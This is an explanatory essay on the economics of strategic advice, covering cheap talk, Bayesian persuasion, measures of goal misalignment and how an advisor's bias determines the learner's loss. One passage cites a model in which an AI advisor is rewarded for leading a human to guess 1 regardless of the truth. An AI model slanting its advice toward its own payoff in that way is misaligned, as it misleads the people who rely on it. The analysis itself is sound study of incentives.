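# How the gap between an advisor's goal and a learner's goal determines the learner's loss

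## The advisor, the learner and how a gap between their goals is measured

The economics of strategic advice studies people who must act on information from someone who knows more than they do and wants something slightly different. Savers depend on financial advisors in this way, legislatures on expert committees, and chief executives on consultants. Economists have modelled this situation since the late 1970s, and much of the later work builds on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a better-informed party sends a message to a less-informed one, who then takes an action that affects them both. The difference between their goals can cause the less-informed party no loss, a small loss or a large one. The size of the loss depends heavily on who makes the decision, who can commit in advance, and what the less-informed party knows about the other's motives.

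*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) describes a saver deciding what share of her wealth to put into a risky fund. The right share depends on the fund's expected return, which her advisor knows but she doesn't. The advisor cares somewhat about her welfare, because good advice brings repeat business, but he also earns a commission on every pound she invests.

Most models of advice have the same parts. The state is what the advisor knows and the learner needs to know. In the saver's case, it is the share that would be best for her to invest given the true return. The real world has many more dimensions than one, as the lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare class concedes, but what matters for the decision is which action they make best. The message is whatever the advisor tells her, and the action is the share she then invests. Each person also has a payoff function, which assigns a number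 to every combination of state and action. Economists call the advisor the sender, the expert or the agent, and the learner the receiver, the decision-maker or the principal.

### Loss, and the standard example

The learner's loss is the payoff she would expect if she knew what the advisor knows and chose for herself, minus the payoff she actually expects. A second, lower benchmark is the payoff she would expect if she chose without advice, using only what she believed beforehand.

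Both benchmarks are easy to compute in the standard example in this literature. The state x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner chooses an action a and loses (a − x)², so she wants the action to match the state, and doubling a miss quadruples her loss. The advisor loses (a − x − b)², so his ideal action is x + b. This is always higher than hers by the constant b, which economists call his bias.

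If the learner knew the state, she would choose a = x and lose nothing. With no advice, she has to pick one action for all states, and her expected loss from picking a is (a − ½)² + 1/12. Her best choice is a = ½, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With that choice, she loses almost nothing when the state is near the middle and ¼ when it is at either end. For the saver, an expected loss of 1/12 corresponds to a typical error of about 29 percentage points in the share she invests.

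A learner who makes her own decision and reads the advice correctly has an average loss of at most 1/12, since she can always ignore the advice. Her average loss can be higher if she hands over the decision or takes slanted advice at face value.

How good a result looks depends on the benchmark. Suppose an arrangement leaves the learner with a loss of 0.05 compared with full knowledge. She is missing 60% of what the advice could have been worth to her, but she is still 0.033 better off than with no advice. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, use no advice as the benchmark. In their model, an AI advisor observes a string of bits and a human learner has to guess it. The human's payoff is the number of correct guesses, and the AI's is the number of bits the human guesses to be 1. If a bit is 1 with probability 0.3, a human with no advice guesses 0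 and is right 70% of the time, and they measure the AI's benefit as the improvement over that 70%.

The upper benchmark is what the advisor knows, which may fall short of the truth. Ottaviani also considers an advisor whose signal equals the state with probability t and is otherwise a random draw. Even if this advisor shared the learner's goals exactly, the learner would still have an expected squared error of (1 − t²)/12, which is 0.0625 at t = ½. This error doesn't count as loss here because it comes from the advisor's ignorance, not his motives. A poorly informed advisor also has less to withhold. At t = ½, learning everything he knows would reduce the learner's expected squared error by only about 0.021.

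### Beliefs and equilibrium

Bayes' rule describes how a learner should revise her beliefs after a message. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) defines the probability of an event given an observation as the probability of both together divided by the probability of the observation. Suppose a fund suits 40 of an advisor's 100 clients, and he recommends it to those 40 and to 20 others. A client who hears the recommendation should raise her estimate of the chance that the fund suits her from 40% to 40 out of 60, or about 67%. In the standard example, a learner who is convinced that the state lies in the upper half of the range, but knows nothing more, should choose the average of that half, 0.75.

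To apply the rule she needs to know how the advisor picks his messages, and he picks them with an eye to how she will respond. Equilibrium is the usual way to cut this circle. A strategy for the advisor says which message he sends in each state, and a strategy for the learner says which action she takes after each message. The pair is an equilibrium if neither of them could gain by changing their own strategy while the other's stays put, and if the learner's beliefs follow Bayes' rule. A saver who believes every word of an advisor who inflates his figures is not in equilibrium, because she would gain by discounting them. (For messages that the advisor never sends, Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero, so the modeller has to specify the learner's beliefs separately.)

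The standard version of the equilibrium assumes that the learner knows the advisor's bias exactly and is unsure only about the state. This is a strong assumption, because real savers often have a rough idea of the market but no idea what commission their advisor earns.

### Four ways to measure the gap

The most common measure of the gap between the two goals is a constant bias b. It suits cases where the advisor and the learner agree on how the action should respond to the state but disagree about its level. The MIT lecturer's example is monetary policy, where hawks and doves agree that a weaker economy calls for lower interest rates but disagree, at every point of the cycle, about how low. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (2026) notes that most of the literature on strategic communication models misalignment in this additive way, but it studies advisors who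 react too strongly or too weakly to the state. A single b can't describe an advisor whose ideal action is 1.2 times the state, because his distance from the learner grows from 0.02 when the state is 0.1 to 0.18 when it is 0.9. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) also lets the bias vary with the state.

Another approach uses the weight the advisor puts on a private interest. In the saver's case, Ottaviani writes the advisor's payoff as λ times the client's payoff plus the money he receives. If k is the total commission per unit invested, the advisor gains k from each extra unit and gives the harm to his client a weight of λ. In units that set her risk aversion and the fund's variance to 1, he wants her to invest a = x + k/λ. The constant bias, k/λ, can therefore be derived from the commission and the advisor's concern for his client rather than assumed.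 A commission of 2% and a weight of 0.2 give a bias of 0.1. As λ shrinks, the bias grows without limit, and at λ = 0 the formula breaks down because the advisor no longer has an ideal action that moves with the state. The AI of Yachbes and Tardos is an advisor of that kind, since its payoff rises with every guess of 1, whatever the string is.

Another measure of the gap is the largest difference between the advisor's and learner's payoff functions over all states and actions. It assumes nothing about the functions' shape, so it applies to problems with no natural scale of higher and lower actions. However, it also counts differences that don't affect which actions either party prefers. For example, if an advisor's payoff is his client's payoff plus a flat fee of 1, the largest difference is 1, although the two agree about every decision.

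Where several things matter at once, the gap can be an angle. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, considers an agent who can work on two tasks and whose pay depends on a measured score. One list of numbers, f = (f₁, f₂), records how much each task contributes to what the principal values. A second list, g = (g₁, g₂), records how much each task raises the score. Drawn as arrows, the lists form an angle θ with

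cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| |g|),

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. If both tasks matter equally and the score counts only one of them, the angle is 45 degrees. If the score counts only a task that is worthless to the principal, it is 90 degrees, and chasing the score achieves nothing. Multiplying every entry of g by ten leaves the angle alone, and Gibbons accordingly treats scale and alignment as separate properties. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses the word distortion for this kind of defect in a performance measure, and keeps it apart from risk.

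The measured agreement between two goals also depends on how the tasks affect each other. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares the cosine of the angle to get an index from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). In his example the principal values only the first task, (1, 0), and the score rewards both equally, (1, 1), so the index is ½. If work on either task makes the other easier, the principal's best plan might include one unit of the second task for every two of the first. Rewarding the second task then does less harm, and the index that accounts for this is ¾, even though the two lists are unchanged.

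The measures can also give conflicting results for the same advisor and learner. In the standard example with b = 0.1, the bias looks modest, since the advisor wants the saver to invest ten percentage points more than she should. But the largest difference between their payoffs is 0.21, which occurs when the best share is 1 and she invests nothing, so that she loses 1 and he loses 1.1² = 1.21. This is about two and a half times the 0.083 she would lose without an advisor. Part of the difference comes only from how the advisor's payoff is written. Adding a suitable term that depends only on the state reduces the largest difference to 0.1, which is still more than 0.083, without changing which action he prefers.

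The weight an advisor puts on the client's welfare and the angle between their priorities can also be misleading measures of the gap. An advisor with a 2% commission and a weight of 0.2 on the client has a bias of 0.1, and so does one with a 10% commission and a weight of 1. Both want exactly the same action, but the second would seem far more trustworthy to anyone who looked only at the weights. The angle depends on the units used. If the client's welfare is listed first and the amount invested second, the saver's priorities are (1, 0) and the first advisor's are (0.2, 0.02), a little under 6 degrees apart. If the amount invested is measured in percentage points instead of fractions, the angle drops to less than a tenth of a degree.

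A claim that the learner's loss grows slowly or quickly with the gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure of the gap is used. Solved examples mostly use b. The largest difference is more useful for guarantees that hold without solving a model, and the angle is more useful for questions about pay.

### Loss of information and loss of control

A gap between the advisor's goal and the learner's can hurt the learner in two ways. The advisor's knowledge may fail to reach her, leaving her to decide in partial ignorance, which is a loss of information. Or someone who prefers a different action may use that knowledge to decide, which is a loss of control. This distinction is central to work on who should hold authority, above all Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). Foerster and Habermacher write that a decision-maker who delegates avoids the loss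 of information that comes from communicating with someone who has other objectives, while one who keeps authority accepts noisy communication to avoid the loss of control.

With squared losses, the learner's loss splits exactly into a loss of information and a loss of control. To measure them, states that lead to the same action are grouped together. The spread of the states within each group is the loss of information, because someone who fully used the advisor's knowledge would have told those states apart. The squared distance between the action and the average state of its group is the loss of control, because a learner free to choose for that group would have picked the average. A learner who gets no advice and chooses ½ in every state has only a loss of information. If the advisor chooses and always takes x + b, each state leads to its own action, so there is no spread and the whole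 loss is a loss of control.

Whether the learner loses more by choosing alone or by letting the advisor choose depends on the state. Suppose b is 0.1 and the state is 0.8. On her own, the learner picks 0.5 and loses 0.09, while the advisor would pick 0.9, and she would lose 0.01. If the state is 0.55 instead, she loses only 0.0025 on her own, but still loses 0.01 if the advisor chooses, because he picks 0.65.

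The arrangement between the advisor and the learner determines how the loss is divided. In cheap talk, the advisor sends a message that doesn't directly affect his payoff, commits neither of them to anything and cannot be verified, and the learner then decides. In Bayesian persuasion, he commits in advance to what evidence each state will produce, and she decides after seeing the evidence. Under delegation, she lets him choose the action, either freely or from a restricted set. Under a contract, she pays him according to what he reports, what he does or how things turn out, which changes his payoff function and therefore the gap between their goals.

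## What cheap talk models predict

In cheap talk models, the only thing that restrains an advisor from exaggerating is the learner's knowledge that he wants to. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the advisor tells the learner only which of a few ranges the state lies in, and the ranges tend to widen as the two goals move apart. In the standard example, the learner's loss is at best about a third of the bias b, the gap between the two goals. That figure assumes that she knows b exactly, has only one advisor and hears from him once, with no mediator or noise between them.

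### Why exact honesty unravels

Suppose b is 0.05 and the saver at first believes whatever her advisor tells her. If the right share is 0.40, he wants her to invest 0.45, so he says 0.45. She knows his bias and learns to subtract 0.05. He then says 0.50, she subtracts 0.10, and he keeps raising his number to offset her correction until he reaches the top of the scale.

The same reasoning rules out any equilibrium in which the learner can work out the state exactly. In state x, the advisor could send the message he would send in state x + b. She would then take his ideal action, and his loss would fall from b² to zero.

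An advisor may still tell the truth if the possible states are far enough apart. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) considers a state that can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. With a bias of 3/16, an advisor who sees 0 gains by claiming ¼, because the resulting action is 1/16 from his ideal, while honesty leads to an action 3/16 away. With a bias below 1/8, the smallest available lie would overshoot his ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so he would tell the truth. When the state can be anything between 0 and 1, he can always tell a smaller lie.

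Vague messages work where exact ones fail because an advisor limited to vague messages can tell only big lies. Suppose the learner takes one of several actions depending on what she hears. The advisor prefers whichever is closest to x + b, so between any two actions he prefers the higher one exactly when x + b is above their midpoint. The states that lead to a given action therefore form an unbroken interval, and his message in effect tells her which interval the state is in. The wording doesn't matter, and Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would do just as well.

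The number of intervals is also limited, because neighbouring actions must be at least 2b apart. At the cut between two neighbouring intervals, the advisor is indifferent between their two actions, so his ideal action is halfway between them. The lower action is an average of states below the cut, so it is at least b below his ideal, and the upper action must be equally far above.

### The loss formula

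Call the cuts t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and t_N = 1. Since all states are equally likely, a learner who hears the name of an interval chooses its midpoint. The advisor's indifference at the cut tₙ then means that

tₙ + b = ½ [(tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2],

which rearranges to

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The extra length raises the higher action enough that an advisor just below the cut no longer prefers it.

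If the first interval has length L, the lengths of all N intervals add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The cuts are then at tₙ = n/N − 2bn(N − n).

The learner's expected squared error within an interval is its squared length divided by 12, and the probability that the state falls there is its length. Adding up over all the intervals gives

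loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what N equal intervals would cost her, and the second is the extra cost of their unequal lengths.

With b = 0.05, three intervals fit because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1. Four would need 1.2. The three intervals have lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467. In effect, the advisor says "low", "medium" or "high", and the saver invests about 7%, 30% or 73%. If the right share is at the upper cut, about 46.7%, he would like her to invest about 51.7%. He is indifferent between saying "medium" and "high" there, because the investments they lead to are equally far from the one he wants.

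Her loss is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.0159. Without advice it would be 0.0833, so a bias of five percentage points removes about a fifth of the advice's potential benefit. Roughly four-fifths of the loss comes from the top interval, where "high" covers more than half of the range.

The most informative equilibrium changes with the bias as follows:

| Bias b | Number of intervals | Longest interval | Learner's loss | b/3 |
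|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.0159 | 0.0167 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.0608 | 0.0667 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | – |

An equilibrium with two intervals exists only if the bias is below ¼. Above that, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the advisor's messages carry no information and the learner ignores them. Her loss is then 1/12, the same as with no advisor. Her loss doesn't jump at ¼, because the lower of the two intervals shrinks toward nothing as the bias approaches ¼.

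For small b, the largest possible N is roughly 1/√(2b), so each term of the formula is about b/6 and the loss is about b/3. This approximation is exact at every bias where the number of intervals changes (1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on). Between those values, the true loss is at most 14% lower.

A loss proportional to b is large compared with the disagreement that causes it. If the learner's action were off by a bias of 0.01, she would lose 0.0001. Under cheap talk with the same bias, she loses 33 times as much. For the saver, this loss corresponds to a typical error of nearly 6 percentage points, although her advisor only wants her to invest one point more than she should.

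All of this loss comes from lost information, because the learner chooses the average state in each interval. For the same reason, the advisor doesn't get a higher investment on average. His expected loss is always hers plus b². With b = 0.05, he loses 0.0184. He would lose only 0.0025 if he could commit to telling the truth, but in cheap talk he has no way to do so.

### How far the result generalises

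The interval structure also holds without a uniform state or squared losses. Crawford and Sobel's theorem covers smooth payoffs with a single peak, as long as both parties want higher actions in higher states and the advisor's ideal action is always on the same side of the learner's. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a correct proof of the theorem.

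Two results suggest that the learner's loss disappears as the advisor's and learner's goals converge. Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that the most informative equilibrium approaches full information as the two parties' preferences converge. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game*, established almost full revelation for Crawford and Sobel's general model when preferences are close.

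Neither result gives the rate at which the learner's loss grows with the bias. Dilmé derived one for small biases that can differ from state to state. In the uniform case, each interval is longer than the one before by four times the local bias, so the squared length rises by about eight times the local bias per unit of the state. With a constant bias b, the squared length near state x is about 8bx. Dividing by 12 gives the learner's expected loss near x, and averaging over all states gives b/3 again. If the probability density is instead proportional to the state, the same method gives about 0.27b. High states are then more likely, so the learner chooses an action nearer the top of each interval, which is closer to what the advisor wants.

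The formula also shows that the size of the gap in each state isn't enough to determine the loss. In every state, an advisor who overreacts, with ideal action x + s(x − ½), disagrees with the learner by as much as one who underreacts, with ideal action x − s(x − ½). For small s, however, the learner loses about s/36 with the overreacting advisor and about s/18, twice as much, with the underreacting one. The overreacting advisor can be very precise near ½, where he agrees with her, and grows vaguer towards the extremes. With the underreacting advisor, the intervals are short at both ends and lengthen towards the middle, even though the two agree there.

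Reducing disagreement in only some states can increase the learner's loss. Halving the underreacting advisor's bias only for states above ½ raises the loss from s/18 to s/16. The intervals shorten again above ½ because he pulls towards the middle, and they shorten more slowly when that pull is weaker. Dilmé gives the example of a central bank that wants to steady the private sector's expectations. Replacing its governor with one who is equally hawkish on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation may make the bank's announcements less informative. Shrinking the bias by the same factor in every state always reduces the learner's loss.

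Imprecision can also spread from states where the parties disagree to states where they don't. Eliaz and Frug (2023) found that, when losses are symmetric, even very rare states of disagreement make communication coarse everywhere. This could happen at the edge of an interval. Suppose the advisor lumps together the states in an interval and reports the states above it exactly. If the state is just below the top of the interval, he would rather claim that it is just above than lump it in with much lower states, even if he has no bias there. So he can't report the states above the interval exactly either.

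### When a tiny bias does lasting damage

The limit theorems above rely on smooth payoffs. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) looks at payoffs with a kink. Suppose the learner's loss is the distance between the action and the state. The advisor's loss is the same distance if the action is too low, but half that distance if the action is too high. Both want the action to equal the state, so b is zero.

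This advisor is indifferent at a cut between two intervals only if the higher action is twice as far from the cut as the lower one. Each interval is therefore twice as long as the one below it, instead of longer by a fixed amount. There can be any number of intervals, but the top one always covers at least half of the range.

Complete honesty is also an equilibrium here, since the two agree about the best action in every state. But it is fragile. If the advisor wants an action even slightly above the state, or sees the state with even slight noise, exact honesty unravels as before and only equilibria close to the doubling intervals remain. (Noise matters because an advisor who is unsure of the state leans towards the error he minds less, and this creates a small bias.)

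In the best of these equilibria, the learner's expected error is close to 1/12, compared with 1/4 without advice. An arbitrarily small bias thus removes a third of the advice's value to her, and reducing the bias further barely helps. With smooth payoffs, the same reduction would have brought her loss close to zero.

Dilmé (2023), *Communication between unbiased agents*, shows that as the number of messages grows, communication between unbiased parties approaches full information if and only if both weigh small upward errors against small downward errors in the same proportion. One reading is that the distance between ideal actions is the wrong measure of the gap in such cases, because it is zero even when the parties still differ in an important way. Dilmé suggests this might matter in a firm where two managers both want to maximise profits, but one minds overproduction more and the other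 minds underproduction more. Spector (2002), *Failure of communication despite close preferences*, had already found a class of games in which communication may fail even though the parties' preferences are very close.

### Which equilibrium to expect

The losses in the table are for the most informative equilibrium, but there are usually others. With b = 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with two intervals, a cut at 0.4 and a loss of 0.0233. A third equilibrium is babbling, with a loss of 0.0833. Babbling is always an equilibrium, because an advisor who is ignored has no reason to base his message on what he knows, and a learner has no reason to listen to a message that isn't based on what the advisor knows.

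Under a regularity condition that the standard example meets, there is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of intervals, and both parties expect to do better with more intervals (Sobel 2007, *Cheap Talk*). This doesn't guarantee that they will settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) point out in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* that the two parties agree only until the advisor learns the state. For example, if b is 0.05 and the state is 0.45, the advisor wants the action 0.5, which is exactly what babbling gives him. With three intervals he would get 0.3.

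The usual ways of ruling out implausible equilibria don't help. They restrict what the learner may believe after an unexpected message, but because messages are free, any equilibrium outcome can be sustained with every message in use, leaving none unexpected. The economist Joseph Farrell had earlier proposed assuming that some messages always go unused and that the learner must interpret them in specific ways. This rules out too many equilibria. In the standard example, it eliminates all of them whenever there is more than one.

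Chen and colleagues suggest testing an equilibrium by looking at the advisor who sees the lowest state, 0. Everyone knows he would like the state to seem higher, so the learner should believe him if he admits that it is 0. An equilibrium is suspect if he would rather admit this than send his equilibrium message. Admitting it gives him a loss of b², while the equilibrium message leads the learner to choose the midpoint of the first interval, so he sends that message only if the interval is no longer than 4b. With b = 0.05, the limit is 0.2. The first interval is 0.133 long in the three-interval equilibrium, 0.4 in the two-interval one and 1 under babbling, so only the most informative equilibrium passes. In the standard example this is true for every bias, because whenever the first interval is longer than 4b, an equilibrium with one more interval also exists.

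They support the test by changing the game. In one version, there is a small chance that the advisor is simply honest and the learner simply believes him. In another, lying slightly lowers the advisor's payoff. If the advisor sends higher messages in higher states and the learner takes higher actions after higher messages, the equilibria of these games approach one that passes the test as the changes shrink to nothing. Wolitzky notes that it isn't clear whether either ingredient alone would be enough.

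Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, also assume that both parties treat higher messages as meaning higher states. They then discard any strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another, and repeat this with the strategies that remain. Only the most informative equilibrium survives. The parties also reach it if each keeps adjusting to what the other did last. In this equilibrium, an advisor with an upward bias uses only the top of the scale. For example, if he has ten grades and three things to say, he uses the three highest.

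This argument for the most informative equilibrium is reasonable, but it assumes a shared language in which "more" means more, and a regularity condition that can fail outside the standard example. So b/3 is best treated as the loss a learner can hope for from plain talk. If she and her advisor never settle on messages that carry information, she loses 1/12 however small the bias.

### Advice about several things at once

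An advisor who wants a higher action in every state cannot say anything credible about a single quantity, but he can still be informative if he knows about two. Wolitzky illustrates this with a seller who has two goods and only wants to make a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller knows both values. Only the buyer knows the value of her alternative to buying, which is also between 0 and 1.

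The seller can credibly tell the buyer which good is better, since he doesn't care which one she buys, but he can't credibly say that both are excellent. With his advice, she expects the better good to be worth ⅔, and her probability of buying rises from ½ to ⅔. Her loss compared with knowing both values falls from 0.125 to about 0.028. She gets more than three-quarters of what his knowledge could be worth to her, even though his interest in a sale has nothing to do with her welfare.

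Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, proved that an advisor can be credible even if it cares far more about one dimension than another. In their example, a news network wants its audience to take two political scandals seriously, but gains four times as much from concern about the first. The seriousness of the two scandals can be plotted as a point in a square, with one scandal on each axis. A line through the centre divides the square, and the network tells the audience which side of the line the truth is on. Rotating the line half a turn swaps the two sides, so if the network preferred one message at the start, it prefers the other at the end. At some angle in between, it must be indifferent between the two messages, so it has no reason to lie.

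If the seriousness of each scandal is uniform between 0 and 1, the audience's estimate for both starts at 0.5. With the right dividing line between the two messages, playing up the first scandal raises the audience's estimate of its seriousness only to 0.56 and lowers the estimate for the second to 0.26. Playing up the second raises its estimate to 0.74 and lowers the first to 0.44. The audience discounts the story the network is keen to tell, and both messages benefit the network equally.

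The argument works in two or more dimensions for any continuous advisor payoff that doesn't depend on the state. If the payoff is also linear, the advisor can use repeated subdivision to reveal almost everything in all dimensions but one. Both results hold however large the advisor's bias is, provided that the learner knows what the advisor wants.

Researchers dispute how robust this result is. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several dimensions and found that when conflicts are very large, informative equilibria exist only under knife-edge assumptions. Wolitzky has a related worry that, because the advisor in these equilibria is indifferent between all of his messages, the slightest private preference for one of them could decide what he says, whatever the state. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply with several extensions. In one, the advisor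 might have any of a finite number of motives, and he can still be informative if he knows about more dimensions than there are possible motives. The seller example is convincing because the seller has no stake in which good the buyer picks. He could still be informative if his commissions differed slightly and the buyer knew it, but perhaps not if the difference were secret.

### Numbers that are costly to distort

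Many advisors have to report a number that they can't choose freely. A financial analyst's price target, for example, should be related to the output of the analyst's own valuation model. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) studies an advisor who sees the state and a private, possibly noisy reference figure of this kind. He can report any number, but his penalty grows with its distance from his reference figure.

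This cost stops the escalating exaggeration that makes exact honesty impossible in cheap talk. Each further exaggeration costs the advisor more than the last, so the advisor stops at a point the learner can work out. In Bertomeu's main example, the state and the noise are normally distributed, and losses and reporting costs are quadratic. An advisor with a larger bias inflates every report by a larger constant, but the learner subtracts it, so her loss doesn't depend on the bias. Her remaining loss comes from the noise in the reference figure.

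Whether a number beats plain talk therefore depends on the bias. Suppose that the state and the noise both have a variance of 1, and that the advisor dislikes being one unit away from his reference figure as much as he dislikes an action one unit away from his ideal. By Bertomeu's formulas, the learner's expected squared error is about 0.28 with the number alone, whatever the bias. With a bias of ½, her error is about 0.66 under plain talk with two labels. As the bias approaches zero, plain talk approaches full information and so becomes better than the number.

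Advisors can also combine the two, as analysts do when they issue a "buy" or "hold" recommendation with a price target. With a bias of ½ in the example above, the combination is better for both parties than either the label or the number alone. When the bias is small enough, Bertomeu proves that the label alone is best, the combination second and the number alone worst. The labels are already precise in that case, so the number adds little, and it makes the higher label more tempting, which forces the intervals to widen. In a numerical illustration with a uniform state, however, adding the number to the label increases the loss by only about 1%. Asking a closely aligned advisor for both therefore does little harm, but replacing his verbal judgement with a noisy number could do more.

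In this model, the advisor's number becomes more informative as the penalty per unit of distortion falls. As that penalty approaches zero, he stretches his reports over an ever wider scale, so the noise in his reference figure becomes small by comparison and the learner's information becomes nearly perfect. At exactly zero, however, the game turns back into cheap talk. The gain in information depends on the learner reading every point of the stretched scale correctly. The advisor's total penalty doesn't vanish along with the penalty per unit, and it can grow without bound if the state has no lower limit.

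## What persuasion models predict when the advisor chooses the evidence

In Bayesian persuasion, unlike in cheap talk, the advisor can commit in advance to a rule for producing evidence, and the learner sees both the rule and the result. In the standard example, this commitment eliminates her loss, however large his bias is. In other cases, he commits to producing evidence that changes her decisions but doesn't benefit her. Her loss depends less on the size of their disagreement than on whether he wants her action to follow the state of the world.

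### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, an investigation is a rule that gives the probability of each possible report if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent. The law requires the prosecutor to disclose the full outcome.

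Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation that works best for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees incriminating evidence, she thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

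She is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, so she is still right 70% of the time. Compared with acquitting everyone, she makes 30 wrongful convictions instead of 30 wrongful acquittals. With full knowledge she would always be right, so her loss is 0.3 with or without the evidence. The evidence doesn't help her because acquitting is at least as good as convicting after either report.

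### Finding the advisor's best evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method works with the learner's beliefs instead of the reports. Averaged over the possible reports, her beliefs after the evidence must equal her prior. In the example, her belief that the defendant is guilty ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. They prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so the advisor can produce any distribution of beliefs with the right average. The probability of sending a report in a given state is the report's overall probability times the belief in that state that the report should create, divided by the state's prior probability. For incriminating evidence against an innocent defendant, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7.

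The advisor's best expected payoff can be read off a graph of his payoff against the learner's belief, given what she will do at each belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is 0 for beliefs below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards. If the evidence leads to one of two beliefs, his expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best he can achieve at each prior forms the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph. The prosecutor's envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to ½, then stays flat. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is his conviction rate.

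The shape of the graph also shows how much the advisor reveals. If it bends upwards everywhere, he reveals everything, because he gains from spreading the learner's beliefs as widely as possible. If it bends downwards everywhere, he reveals nothing.

The solution assumes that the judge convicts when she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. This hardly matters in the example, since the prosecutor could make her strictly prefer to convict by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that with finitely many states and actions, the advisor's equilibrium payoff typically doesn't depend on how the learner breaks ties.

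### How the loss depends on the gap

The prosecutor above doesn't care about justice. Suppose instead that his payoff falls by λ for each innocent person the judge convicts. If she convicts when she believes the defendant is guilty with probability μ, his expected payoff is 1 − λ(1 − μ). He could keep the old investigation, under which she convicts 60% of defendants at a belief of ½, and get 0.6(1 − λ/2), or 0.6 − 0.3λ. Or he could reveal the truth and get 0.3. Since his payoff is linear in μ between ½ and 1, no investigation between these two beats both.

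The prosecutor does better with the old investigation whenever λ is below 1, so the judge's loss stays at 0.3 throughout that range. When λ is above 1, he does better by revealing the truth, and her loss is zero. At exactly 1, he is indifferent to convicting innocent people, and her loss can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

These preferences amount to putting a weight of λ/2 on the judge's payoff and the rest on convictions, so the two goals coincide at λ = 2. A prosecutor who gives justice a weight of 0.49 is as useless to the judge as one who ignores it, and one who gives it a weight of 0.51 is as useful as one who shares her goals completely. His own expected payoff has no such jump. It falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 as λ rises to 1, and then stays there. (A committed advisor can never cost the learner more than twice the largest difference between their payoff functions, but that general limit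 is too loose to reveal the step.)

In the standard example, the learner's loss is zero at every bias, so there is no step. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, point out that an advisor who can commit does best by announcing the state truthfully. As in cheap talk, his expected loss is the learner's plus b², where b is the bias, so he can only reduce his loss by reducing hers. At b = 0.3, a committed advisor still tells her the exact state, although she would learn nothing from cheap talk.

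Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows why the two cases differ. A politician wants the policy a to match the state x. A lobbyist wants it to equal αx + (1 − α)x*, where x* is a fixed policy above anything the politician would choose and α is between 0 and 1. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the policy and the one they want. The lobbyist therefore wants the policy to move by α when the state moves by 1. If he reveals everything, it moves by 1, which is 1 − α too much. If he reveals nothing, it doesn't move, which is α too little. He commissions a fully revealing study if α is above ½ and no study if it is below. If the state is uniform on [0, 1], the politician's expected loss drops from 1/12 to zero as α rises past ½.

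The position of x* makes the average policy worse for the advisor, but it doesn't affect what he reveals, because no evidence can change that average. An advisor with a constant bias, who wants policy to move one for one with the state, reveals everything. So does an advisor who overreacts to the state (α above 1), however much he overreacts. In cheap talk, by contrast, both a constant bias and overreaction make the advisor's messages vaguer.

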